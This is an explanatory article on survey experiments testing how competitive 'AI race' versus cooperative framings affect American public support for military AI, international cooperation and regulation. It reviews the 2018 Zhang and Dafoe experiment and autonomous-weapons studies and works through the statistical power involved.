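# Survey experiments comparing competitive and cooperative framings of AI governance

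## Race messages, cooperation messages and how an experiment compares them

Survey experiments on AI governance test whether the way a message describes artificial intelligence changes what people want governments to do about it. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of a text or question, then compare the answers across versions. The experiments of interest here compare competitive and cooperative framings. A competitive framing presents AI mainly as a contest with a rival country, usually China. A cooperative framing presents it mainly as a shared danger or benefit that calls for joint action between countries. American politicians, companies and campaigners use both. Few experiments have tested either framing on AI rules directly, so much of the nearest evidence comes from studies of weapons, competition law and climate treaties.

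### The two messages in use

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies used those fears. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with money from Meta, ran AI race ads on Facebook and television. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that this tactic was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can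 get it done."

The cooperative framing has less funding and draws more of its support from academics. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American models with its r1 in January 2025, Goldstein and Salib argued that the rational response was "international collaboration, not an AI race". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips to check compliance. By July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI firms had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

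Public figures voiced both messages that September. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The last step of his plan was an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. President Trump answered a day later that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In the same report, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over AI risk, hoped that China would agree to "mutual slowing". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, sided with Trump, saying that if Congress were to "hyper-regulate" AI, "we'll lose the race to China" (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

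The government's subsequent actions fit neither message neatly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that Trump ruled out closer cooperation the day after the visit ended, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later, he and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

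Real texts also mix the framings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls in a single sentence for coordinating with China on safety and for maintaining export controls, the rules that keep advanced chips out of China. He also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An experimenter who wants to know which framing affects people has to write a separate paragraph for each, and both will be more one-sided than what a politician would write.

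### Three kinds of support

Support for "AI governance" covers three separate attitudes. The first is toward domestic rules, meaning what American law should require of American developers. The second is toward agreements with other countries, in which the United States accepts a limit because China accepts it too. The third is toward building up AI through more data centers, research money and military AI. A message can change any one of these attitudes without changing the others.

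In Washington, the race message has been used to support different policies. Under President Biden, as Transformer recounts, fear of China was used to justify export controls, and under Trump it was used to justify removing regulatory barriers. Defense contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI used it to ask for military spending, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, used it to argue for more government control, saying that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important thing the government could control.

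A respondent who finds a race message convincing might want a bigger military AI program without changing their opinion of safety tests. Someone persuaded by a cooperative message might favor a treaty with China but still oppose the same limits if they applied only to Americans. Hal Brands makes the same connection in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), which says that a country thinking about pacing AI also has to secure Chinese restraint. Even "an agreement" could mean anything from a hotline for incidents to a cap on training. A claim that race messages change support for AI policy therefore means little unless readers know which question the respondents answered.

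### Three predictions about rules at home

The usual prediction is that a race message lowers support for domestic rules. The reasoning is that if rules slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on, the United States loses ground even though its own AI keeps improving. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the political version of this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it works only if a lead won by speed lasts, rules slow innovation, and the security gained by being ahead outweighs the harm the rules would have prevented. Abiri, a law professor, rejects all three assumptions, noting, for instance, that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

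In an experiment, though, whether respondents accept those premises while reading matters more than whether the premises are true. A short race message mostly covers losing ground and leaves readers to supply the other premises. A respondent who doubts that safety tests slow anyone down has no reason to change their answer.

It is just as easy to argue that race messages increase support for regulation. To make the race seem worth winning, a speaker has to describe AI as powerful enough to decide wars, and a listener may conclude that the government should control anything that powerful. Race messages often mention theft as well. In a speech at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which Abiri quotes, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation and also warned that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes. A listener could come away wanting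 fewer rules or stricter security at AI companies. Abiri argues that a race without guardrails endangers every country in it. That argument concerns good policy rather than public opinion, but a reader of a race message could reach the same conclusion unaided.

Whether a race message or a cooperation message wins more support may depend on the rule in the question. A race against China fits a rule protecting models from foreign theft more obviously than one requiring tests of hiring software for discrimination.

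The race message may also have no effect because respondents already know it. Transformer calls the race story "so well-worn" that many influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington take it as fact. That judgment doesn't show how widely the story is known outside those circles, although television ads and a president who repeats it to reporters must have spread it to some extent. A familiar message may have changed respondents' views years before the survey, in which case reading one more paragraph would add little. An average effect of zero could also occur because some respondents turned against rules while others turned toward them, and the average alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

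### What random assignment adds

Ordinary polls cannot show which of these predictions is right. In five polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Years of race messages may have failed to persuade people, or the share might have been even higher without them. Comparing people who have heard many such messages with people who have heard few does not help much, because the two groups also watch different news and vote for different parties.

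Random assignment avoids the problem. In an invented example, researchers recruit 1,000 adults, and a computer randomly assigns them to two groups of 500. One group reads a paragraph warning that China is about to overtake the United States in AI. The other, the control group, sees no persuasive message. Everyone then rates a law that would require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Because chance decided who read the paragraph, the two groups should have about the same mix of ages, parties, news habits and traits that nobody measured.

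The treatment effect is the average difference between a group that saw a message and the control group. If the control group averages 5.0 and the message group 4.7, the estimated effect is −0.3 points. Whether that is large depends on how much people disagree to begin with, which the standard deviation measures. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about two thirds of respondents fall within 1.5 points of the average. Dividing 0.3 by 1.5 turns the effect into a fall of 0.2 standard deviations, which readers can compare with results from studies that use other scales. For example, a fall of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, is also a fall of 0.2 standard deviations.

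To compare the two framings, the researchers add another 500 people who read a cooperative paragraph. Suppose they average 5.1. The two message groups then differ by 0.4 points, and three quarters of that difference comes from the race paragraph. The researchers can tell this only by comparing each group with the control group. Without it, the whole difference could just as well have come from the cooperative paragraph.

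The wording can also distort the comparison. If the cooperative paragraph describes an AI catastrophe and the race paragraph doesn't, any difference in readers' answers may come entirely from the mention of catastrophe. Researchers can address this by describing the same danger in both paragraphs, or by adding a group that reads about the danger with no mention of other countries.

### How small an effect a study can find

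Chance never makes two groups exactly alike. Even if the paragraph had no effect whatever, the averages would differ a little, and the standard error measures how large such accidental differences tend to be. With answers in units of standard deviations, the average of 500 people has a variance of 1/500. The variances of the two groups add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(1/500 + 1/500) = √(2/500) ≈ 0.063 standard deviations.

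By the usual convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, since chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Here the threshold is 1.96 × 0.063, or about 0.12. But a true effect of exactly 0.12 would clear the threshold only about half the time, because estimates scatter on both sides of the truth. To clear it 80% of the time, the true effect has to be larger by a further 0.84 standard errors. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives 2.8, and so the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the study would find 80% of the time, is

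2.8 × 0.063 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations.

On the seven-point scale of the example that is just over a quarter of a point. On a yes-or-no question with opinion split near the middle, where the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, it is a swing of about nine points. One paragraph in an online survey would have to be quite persuasive to manage that. The same arithmetic for other group sizes:

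| People per group | Standard error (standard deviations) | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Same effect on an evenly split yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.089 | 0.25 | 13 points |
| 500 | 0.063 | 0.18 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.13 | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 0.032 | 0.09 | 4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 3 points |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, and testing whether a message affects Democrats and Republicans differently takes many more still.

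A finding of "no significant effect" does not mean that a message has no effect. If a race message lowered support for safety tests by 0.1 standard deviations, or five percentage points on an evenly split question, that could decide a close vote. Yet a study with 500 people per group would detect the effect only about 35% of the time. A careless reader of the studies that missed it would conclude that race messages don't work.

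The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, is a better guide. An estimate of −0.05 from groups of 500 has an interval from about −0.17 to +0.07, so the true effect could be a sizable fall in support or a small rise. An estimate of −0.01 from groups of 5,000 has an interval from about −0.05 to +0.03, so it is fair to say that any average effect of that message on that question is small.

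Small studies can also mislead by exaggerating effects. With 500 people per group, an estimate must be at least about 0.12 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.05, every significant result overstates its size at least twofold.

To claim that one framing beats the other, researchers also have to test the difference between them directly. Suppose a cooperative paragraph raises support for rules by 0.13 standard deviations, which is just significant, and a race paragraph raises it by 0.08, which is not. It would be a mistake to report that cooperation works and competition doesn't, because the two estimates differ by only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.063, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

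## The 2018 experiment on a US–China AI arms race

In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov ran a real experiment much like the invented one above, with 2,000 American adults in four groups of about 500. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported it as part of a long survey on what Americans think of AI. Baobao Zhang was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They tested one competitive message and two warnings about a shared danger, and measured support for military AI and for cooperation with China. They didn't measure support for domestic regulation, such as rules on American AI companies. The results describe opinion in 2018, a year after China published its AI plan and more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

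### Four versions of one news item

Every respondent first read, in a single sentence, that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control. The 510 people in the control group read only this sentence, while everyone else also read one of three continuations.

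In the pro-nationalist article, which was given to 505 people, some leaders in the US military and the tech industry call for much more government spending on AI research to keep American AI ahead of China's. They also want the government to work with tech companies on advanced systems, particularly for military use. The article quotes a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who wrote that China had "assembled the basic components required for winning the AI arms race" and compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.

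The arms-race-risk article (493 people) opens with "prominent thinkers" who fear extreme dangers. According to the article, the US and China may try to stay ahead by deploying military AI that they don't fully understand or control. This could cause a catastrophic accident, such as a rapid automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. The article closes with Elon Musk's claim that national competition for AI superiority is the "most likely cause of World War Three".

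The common-humanity article (492 people) contains the same warning, word for word, but ends with the views of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died that March. Hawking said that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization" unless people learn to avoid its risks, and that with proper management researchers "can create AI for the good of the world".

The first of these is plainly a competitive framing. The other two are cooperative only in a loose sense. Both describe a danger that the two countries share, but neither includes a proposal for a joint response. Readers have to infer for themselves that the danger is a reason to make a deal with China.

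### Two statements, each with a cost attached

Respondents then saw two statements in random order and rated each from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". Its examples were more research money for the military and universities, and work with tech companies on AI for military use.

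The second was that the United States should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Its examples were joint work between American and Chinese AI labs and the two countries "creating and committing to common safety standards".

Including a downside in the statements is a sensible precaution, since almost anyone will endorse cooperation or strength without one, but it makes disagreement hard to interpret. Someone who rejects the second statement may dislike cooperation altogether, or may like it but not enough to accept the downside. Others may want common safety standards but object to collaboration between labs. Those standards are the closest the experiment comes to AI rules, but because they appear alongside lab collaboration, the answers can't be used to measure support for standards alone.

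### Small movements

Zhang and Dafoe scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 13% of people answered "don't know" to each statement, a share that hardly varied between groups, and Zhang and Dafoe assigned them the overall average. Applying that rule to the percentages they published gives these figures:

| Group | Agree with more military AI | Average score | Agree with cooperation | Average score |
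|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Pro-nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| Arms-race risk | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

Every average falls between "neither agree nor disagree" and "somewhat agree". Zhang and Dafoe found that only one of the six differences from the control group was statistically significant. The article on the risks of an arms race lowered support for military investment, but it did not detectably raise support for working with China.

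The pro-nationalist article failed at its own job. People who had just read a case for spending more on AI were, if anything, slightly less keen on military investment than people who had not. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about −0.21 to +0.06 points, which rules out any large gain. (This interval and the other calculations below ignore the survey weights, which adjust the sample to match the population. They therefore make the estimates look a little more precise than they are.)

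The results on cooperation are less conclusive. The standard deviation on this scale is about 1.1 points, so a study of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 points or more. The interval for the pro-nationalist article runs from −0.23 to +0.04, and for the arms-race-risk article from −0.09 to +0.19. Either article could have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

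Zhang and Dafoe do not discuss how the pro-nationalist article compares directly with the two warnings. Support for cooperation averaged 0.60 among readers of the warnings and 0.46 among readers of the pro-nationalist article. The gap of 0.14 points, or about 0.13 standard deviations, is a little over twice its standard error, and about two thirds of it comes from the pro-nationalist article lowering support. Support for military investment was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.52 and 0.54. A gap found by searching through finished results is weak evidence, but a larger study could usefully test whether competitive framing somewhat reduces support for cooperation without increasing support for military investment.

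### What "27%" measures

Zhang and Dafoe write that the arms-race-risk article decreased agreement with military investment "by 27%". Most readers would take this to mean that the share of people who agreed fell by 27 percentage points, or that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds. In fact agreement fell from 49% to 46%. The figure matches the relative fall in the average score:

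(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 0.27.

A percentage of this kind depends on where the scale's zero is. If Zhang and Dafoe had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. The drop of 0.17 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, is the same under either scoring, so it is a better measure of the effect. In their executive summary, Zhang and Dafoe describe the article as "slightly" decreasing support, which is fairer than the percentage.

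Most of the change was at the ends of the scale. In the control group, 23% strongly agreed and 14% disagreed somewhat or strongly, compared with 18% and 20% of those who read the arms-race-risk article. The share who "somewhat" agreed was slightly higher among the readers.

### People who wanted both

Zhang and Dafoe found almost no relationship between wanting more military AI and wanting to work with China. The correlation across the whole sample was −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that support for one policy fell in proportion as support for the other rose, and 0 would mean that one answer didn't help predict the other. If respondents had treated race and cooperation as opposites, supporters of one policy would have tended to oppose the other, making the correlation strongly negative.

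In the arms-race-risk group the correlation was −0.12, and Zhang and Dafoe conclude that these readers were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive. That is a lot to conclude from a small correlation, since one answer accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the other. The control group's correlation was −0.06, according to the report's *Appendix C*, and with groups of 500 a gap of 0.06 between two correlations is about one standard error.

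Zhang and Dafoe also write that 29% of those who favored cooperation agreed with military investment. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero. If the answers are almost unrelated, supporters of cooperation should favor military investment about as often as everyone else, or roughly half the time. The 29% looks more like the share of all respondents with opinions who agreed with both statements. Between 55% and 57% of those respondents favored each policy, so about 31% would favor both if the answers were unrelated. If so, more supporters of cooperation also favored military investment than the report suggests.

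In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang said respondents "don't seem to understand that there's a trade-off between the two". When the interviewer asked whether this was misunderstanding or hopeful thinking, Zhang said the question needed further investigation.

A third possibility is that the respondents were being consistent. The first statement is only that investment *may* worsen the race, and a person can want a stronger military in case talks fail or as leverage in them. The answers may also partly reflect some people's tendency to agree with any survey statement, which pushes the correlation upward and could hide a real tension between the two policies. Separate agree-or-disagree questions can't distinguish these explanations because respondents didn't have to choose between the policies.

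Zhang and Dafoe wrote in the heading of their account of the experiment that communicating the dangers of an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs", but none of the articles in the experiment explained them. Zhang and Dafoe recommended that future studies test op-eds or videos explaining that military investment makes cooperation less likely, so the heading is best read as a proposal.

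### One result from six comparisons

Three articles and two statements make six comparisons with the control group. At the usual 5% threshold, if all six were independent and no article had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

The true figure is somewhat lower, because the three articles share a control group and the same people answered both statements. It is still high enough that one significant result in six is weak evidence. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which guards against adding comparisons until one is significant, but it doesn't reduce the chance that at least one of the six planned comparisons will be significant by luck.

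A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For six tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.83%. Zhang and Dafoe applied this correction elsewhere in the same survey, to ten tests of which technologies people count as AI and to thirteen tests on governance challenges. They mention no correction for the arms-race experiment.

A rough calculation from the published answers suggests that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the arms-race-risk group about 1.6% of the time, using the weighted percentages from Zhang and Dafoe's main analysis. That fails the stricter test. With unweighted counts, the figure is about 0.7%, which just passes, so the result is borderline. The estimated effect of 0.15 standard deviations is also below the minimum detectable effect of 0.18 for groups of this size, so it may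 well be exaggerated.

### The same warning twice

Another reason for doubt is that the two warning articles share their first three sentences and differ only in their closing quotations. If reading about catastrophic accidents turned people against military AI, both should have reduced support for it. But the common-humanity group averaged 0.60 on military investment, almost the same as the control group's 0.61. Together, the two warnings lowered support by an average of 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.06, which is not significant.

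The two articles differ by 0.16 points on military investment, a little over two standard errors, so it is worth testing whether the quotations explain the difference. Musk blames competition between nations for a future world war, so a reader could conclude that military investment is itself the danger. Hawking talks about AI in general and ends on a hopeful note, and a reader who wants "proper management" of AI might be happy for the American military to manage it. The speakers could matter as well, since Musk was a famous businessman and Hawking a famous scientist. But the experiment changed the speaker, the claim and the tone together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to attribute Musk's words to Hawking, or have one speaker give both the grim and the hopeful version.

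### What the control group had already read

Every group, including the control group, had just read that leading analysts said an arms race with China was beginning. The experiment therefore measures how each article affected people who had already read about the race. It can't show how reading about the race itself affects opinion, so it is of little help to a politician deciding whether to mention the race at all.

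In another part of the survey, each respondent rated five AI governance challenges drawn at random from a list of thirteen. One of the thirteen was preventing the escalation of a US–China AI arms race. Its description contained the opening sentence of the experiment and, almost word for word, the warning about catastrophic accidents. It went to 766 people, or 38% of the sample. The questionnaire in the report's appendix places these ratings before the experiment. If respondents saw the questions in that order, more than a third of every group, including the control group, had already read most of the arms-race-risk article. Little in it besides Musk's quotation would have been new to them, and the experiment would understate the warning's effect on people reading it for the first time.

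The people who rated that challenge were chosen at random, so researchers could check this just by comparing the articles' effects among people who had seen the description and people who had not. According to the online version of the report's *Appendix A*, the data are public in the Harvard Dataverse archive.

Respondents read the articles and answered the questions in the same survey session, so Zhang and Dafoe could not tell whether the one effect they found lasted beyond it.

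### Views of China in the same survey

Zhang and Dafoe asked two further sets of questions about China, neither of which tested a persuasive message. In one, they randomly assigned each person to rate either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialized countries. Of those asked about American research, 10% called it the best in the world and 36% rated it above average, compared with 7% and 45% for Chinese research. On a scale from 0 to 3, Chinese research scored 0.08 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference. About a quarter of respondents had no opinion.

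Zhang and Dafoe called this an underestimate of both countries, which by most measures led the world in AI. The pro-nationalist article may have failed because many readers already thought China was at least America's equal, so a memo about Chinese progress didn't alarm them. That belief persisted in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), where three times as many people put China ahead as put the United States ahead. Zhang and Dafoe worried that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions, and called for research on how accurate information about both countries affects opinion. None of the articles in their experiment used such information to compare the two countries.

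In the other set, each respondent estimated how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on each of three AI issues from a list of five. The average was highest, at 48%, for making sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. It was lowest, at 40%, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, which Zhang and Dafoe attribute to the two countries' different stances on human rights. The averages for cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and support for workers who lose their jobs to automation were in between.

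On average, people gave cooperation slightly less than an even chance on every issue, although about half agreed that the United States should work hard for it. The two answers are compatible, since people can want their government to try something that will probably fail. A cooperative message could therefore fail to persuade someone who likes the idea but doesn't believe that China would go along. None of the three articles contained anything to reassure such a reader.

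Respondents did take the danger of an arms race seriously. Of those who rated the challenge of preventing one from escalating, 56% said it was very important for governments and tech companies to manage, and another 19% said it was somewhat important. But respondents gave all thirteen challenges nearly identical scores for importance, and this one ranked in the lower half, just behind fairness in hiring software.

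### Repeats and party differences

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with the same articles and statements. Zhang and Dafoe returned to the survey in a conference paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, but its abstract covers the governance challenges and trust in institutions and does not mention the arms-race articles. Research on related questions is also sparse. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. Only 2.5% of the questions about particular uses of AI concerned the military. They warn that findings in this field can quickly become outdated, and the 2018 experiment is now more than eight years old.

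The closest thing to a follow-up is *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a tiny pilot posted on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a regular topic. In it, 42 members of the forum's Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation on AI over the next hundred years. About half were first asked to imagine being president while a Chinese AI system rapidly improved itself and advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. Those who read this scenario gave higher estimates for all four kinds, by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their estimate for a mutual pause in AI development, for example, was 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. A combined test gave a result that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time.

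This does not support the arms-race-risk article. The participants predicted what governments would do, not what they wanted governments to do, and readers of an AI risk forum are a poor guide to the American public. With about 21 people per group, the minimum detectable effect is also close to 0.9 standard deviations, about six times the effect Zhang and Dafoe reported.

Zhang and Dafoe published no results by party for their arms-race experiment. Their sample included 699 Democrats and 470 Republicans, counting as Democrats the independents who lean that way, and 831 independents and others. Divided among four groups, that leaves about 175 Democrats and 118 Republicans for each version of the article. To find a difference in effect by party, researchers would have to subtract one small-sample estimate from another. The minimum detectable difference is then

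2.8 × √(2/175 + 2/118) ≈ 0.47 standard deviations,

about three times the size of the arms-race-risk article's average effect. Anyone can run the breakdown on the public data, but unless the articles moved the two parties very differently, it is likely to come back inconclusive.

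## Experiments on weapons that rivals are said to be building

Experiments on autonomous weapons come closer than the 2018 experiment to showing how news of a race affects people who haven't just read about one. Autonomous weapons, which opponents call killer robots, select and attack targets without human input after launch. Researchers tell a randomly chosen group that other countries are developing these weapons, don't tell the control group, and ask both groups whether the United States should develop them.

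Experiments that tell respondents a rival is building a weapon are the clearest test of a competitive framing so far. The message can be a single factual sentence, with no famous speaker and no talk of catastrophe, so respondents have little else to react to. The message and the question are also about the same thing. Respondents who read that China is building a weapon can see at once why America might want it, whereas those who read that China is ahead in AI have to work out what that means for safety tests. However, these experiments measure support for weapons, and in one case for international limits on them, rather than support for rules on AI companies.

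### Two polls with an "if"

Polls give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 American adults. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported developing AI weapons and 48% opposed it, but 53% wanted the United States to develop them if another country was doing so. An earlier survey by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a similar rise in support, from 30% to 45%. Opposition in that survey fell from 39% to 25% and the share who were unsure barely changed, so on balance the new supporters came from former opponents.

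Neither account mentions random assignment, and the same people seem to have answered both questions. People who have just opposed a weapon and are then asked about it again with "if adversaries have it" added can guess that the new detail is supposed to matter. Some will change their answer for that reason, while others will keep it to look consistent. An experiment avoids both problems by giving each person only one version.

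The polls also asked people to suppose that rivals were building such weapons, rather than telling them so. Many Americans probably already assume that China and Russia are working on them. An "if" question can still change these people's answers by making them think about the rival. But they would learn nothing new from a news report, so the effect of real news could be smaller than 14 or 15 points.

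### Horowitz's experiment and Carpenter's objection

In a 2016 article in the journal *Research & Politics*, Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reported an experiment on attitudes toward autonomous weapons. He randomly assigned some respondents to answer a plain question about the weapons and others to read first about circumstances that might justify them. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016) reports that the protection of troops and the weapons' relative effectiveness both did much to shape attitudes. In a lecture covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz reported that people were more likely to support the weapons after hearing that other nations were developing them. He said their moral qualms went away "all of a sudden" once they heard that adversaries already had the technology.

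A rise in average support can't show that people have dropped their moral objections to autonomous weapons. It could come from people who had no firm view. On the baseline question, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. The rise could also come from people who still think the weapons are wrong but think that facing a rival's without having their own would be worse. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) later found in *Morally opposed?* that moral conviction is common in attitudes to autonomous weapons, though some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially whether civilians are protected.

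Horowitz used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. This affects the percentages more than the comparison between groups, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. The comparison would mislead only if participants reacted to the message differently from other Americans.

The article started an argument about what such experiments measure. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to "the dictates of the public conscience". Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had supported their case with a 2013 survey in which about 55% of Americans opposed the weapons. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the clause, because opposition depended so much on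 context.

Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that asking respondents to assume a weapon saves American soldiers, or works better than the alternatives, is a leading question, and that leading questions can produce almost any answer. The scenarios also all favored the weapons. None had robots malfunctioning or killing civilians, although people in her own survey had raised such fears unprompted. Even if the scenarios changed people's answers, she wrote, they showed when people will set a moral objection aside for practical reasons, not that the objection was weak. She compared the approach to telling people that torture would stop a ticking bomb and then treating their answers as their moral view of torture.

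In reply, Horowitz denied claiming to measure the public conscience. He wanted to find out how the arguments that politicians are likely to use would affect opinion. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, he argued, so their views will form in a debate full of such arguments. He said that plain questions also have problems, because a person who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whether or not the autonomy bothers them. He also pointed out that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He defended leaving out the drawbacks on the grounds that Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, so the harder test was whether favorable information could change their minds. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of the reply, he added that when only the tested wording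 varies, any difference between the groups must reflect that wording.

Horowitz is right about the method for studying race messages. A politician who says that China is building killer robots is loading the question, and the experiment measures the effect of that loading. Carpenter said in a comment on the reply that she objected only to what Horowitz had inferred from this experiment, not to survey experiments in general. Her objection does rule out the common practice of treating support among people who have just read about a rival's weapons as what Americans "really" think about those weapons. Support among people who had just read about a massacre by a malfunctioning drone would be no better a measure.

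Her complaint about one-sidedness is also still valid. Horowitz suspected that negative scenarios would increase opposition and agreed that they were worth testing. Until someone tests both kinds of message together, the experiment shows only the effect of a rivalry message presented without opposing arguments.

### Wanting the weapon and the limit

A 2025 preprint, *AI on the Battlefield?*, examines the same question with 2,500 American respondents. It measures support for developing lethal autonomous weapons and also for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, which Horowitz's critics and supporters had not addressed. Information that rivals or allies were already developing the weapons raised support for developing them, but competition from other countries had no detectable effect on support for the limits.

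The second result makes sense if people can want America to build autonomous weapons and also want to limit them. A respondent might most like neither America nor China to have these weapons, be able to live with both having them, and most fear that only China will. This person wants America to hold back as long as China seems to be doing the same. If they learn that China has started building, they want America to build too, because holding back would now lead to the outcome they fear most. Their answer to the first question changes, but they have no reason to change their answer to the second, since a limit that binds both countries would still give them what they most want. The people in the 2018 survey who favored both military AI and cooperation with China may have reasoned in much the same way.

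Another possible explanation is that news of a rival's program convinces some people that a limit is urgent and others that it is hopeless because the rival will cheat, and the two effects may cancel out. Researchers could test this by asking respondents how likely they think the rival is to keep its word.

How much weight the null result can bear depends on the size of the groups. The preprint's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Suppose the researchers divided the sample equally between people who read about rivals, people who read about allies and a control group. Each group would have about 830 people, and the minimum detectable effect would be

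2.8 × √(2/830) ≈ 0.14 standard deviations,

or about seven points on an evenly split question. A fall of four points in support for limits would more often than not have gone unnoticed. The contrast between support for weapons and support for limits would also need a direct test.

The result for allies is harder to explain by rivalry. News that an ally was developing autonomous weapons also raised support, even though America is in no more danger if Britain, for example, develops them. According to the abstract, security concerns can override opposition to taboo weapons. But news about an ally might instead raise support by suggesting that the technology is feasible and that respectable countries find it acceptable. It might also bother people who want America to be first, and the preprint finds that favorable views of American dominance are associated with support for the weapons. The best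 measure of the effect of rivalry in this design is therefore the difference in support between the rival group and the ally group. If the difference is small, much of the apparent response to a threat may be a response to hearing that other countries are developing the weapons.

The leading military powers have not been offering the global limits that respondents support. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain. A respondent may like a limit that everyone accepts but feel differently about one that China ignores. Experiments on treaty design can test for this difference by varying the terms.

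### Who the enemy is and what it is building

These findings might seem to conflict with *Mind over Metal*, a preregistered experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the stated risk that an autonomous weapon would hit the wrong target and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the risk affected support in similar ways in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Overall support was higher in China than in the other three.

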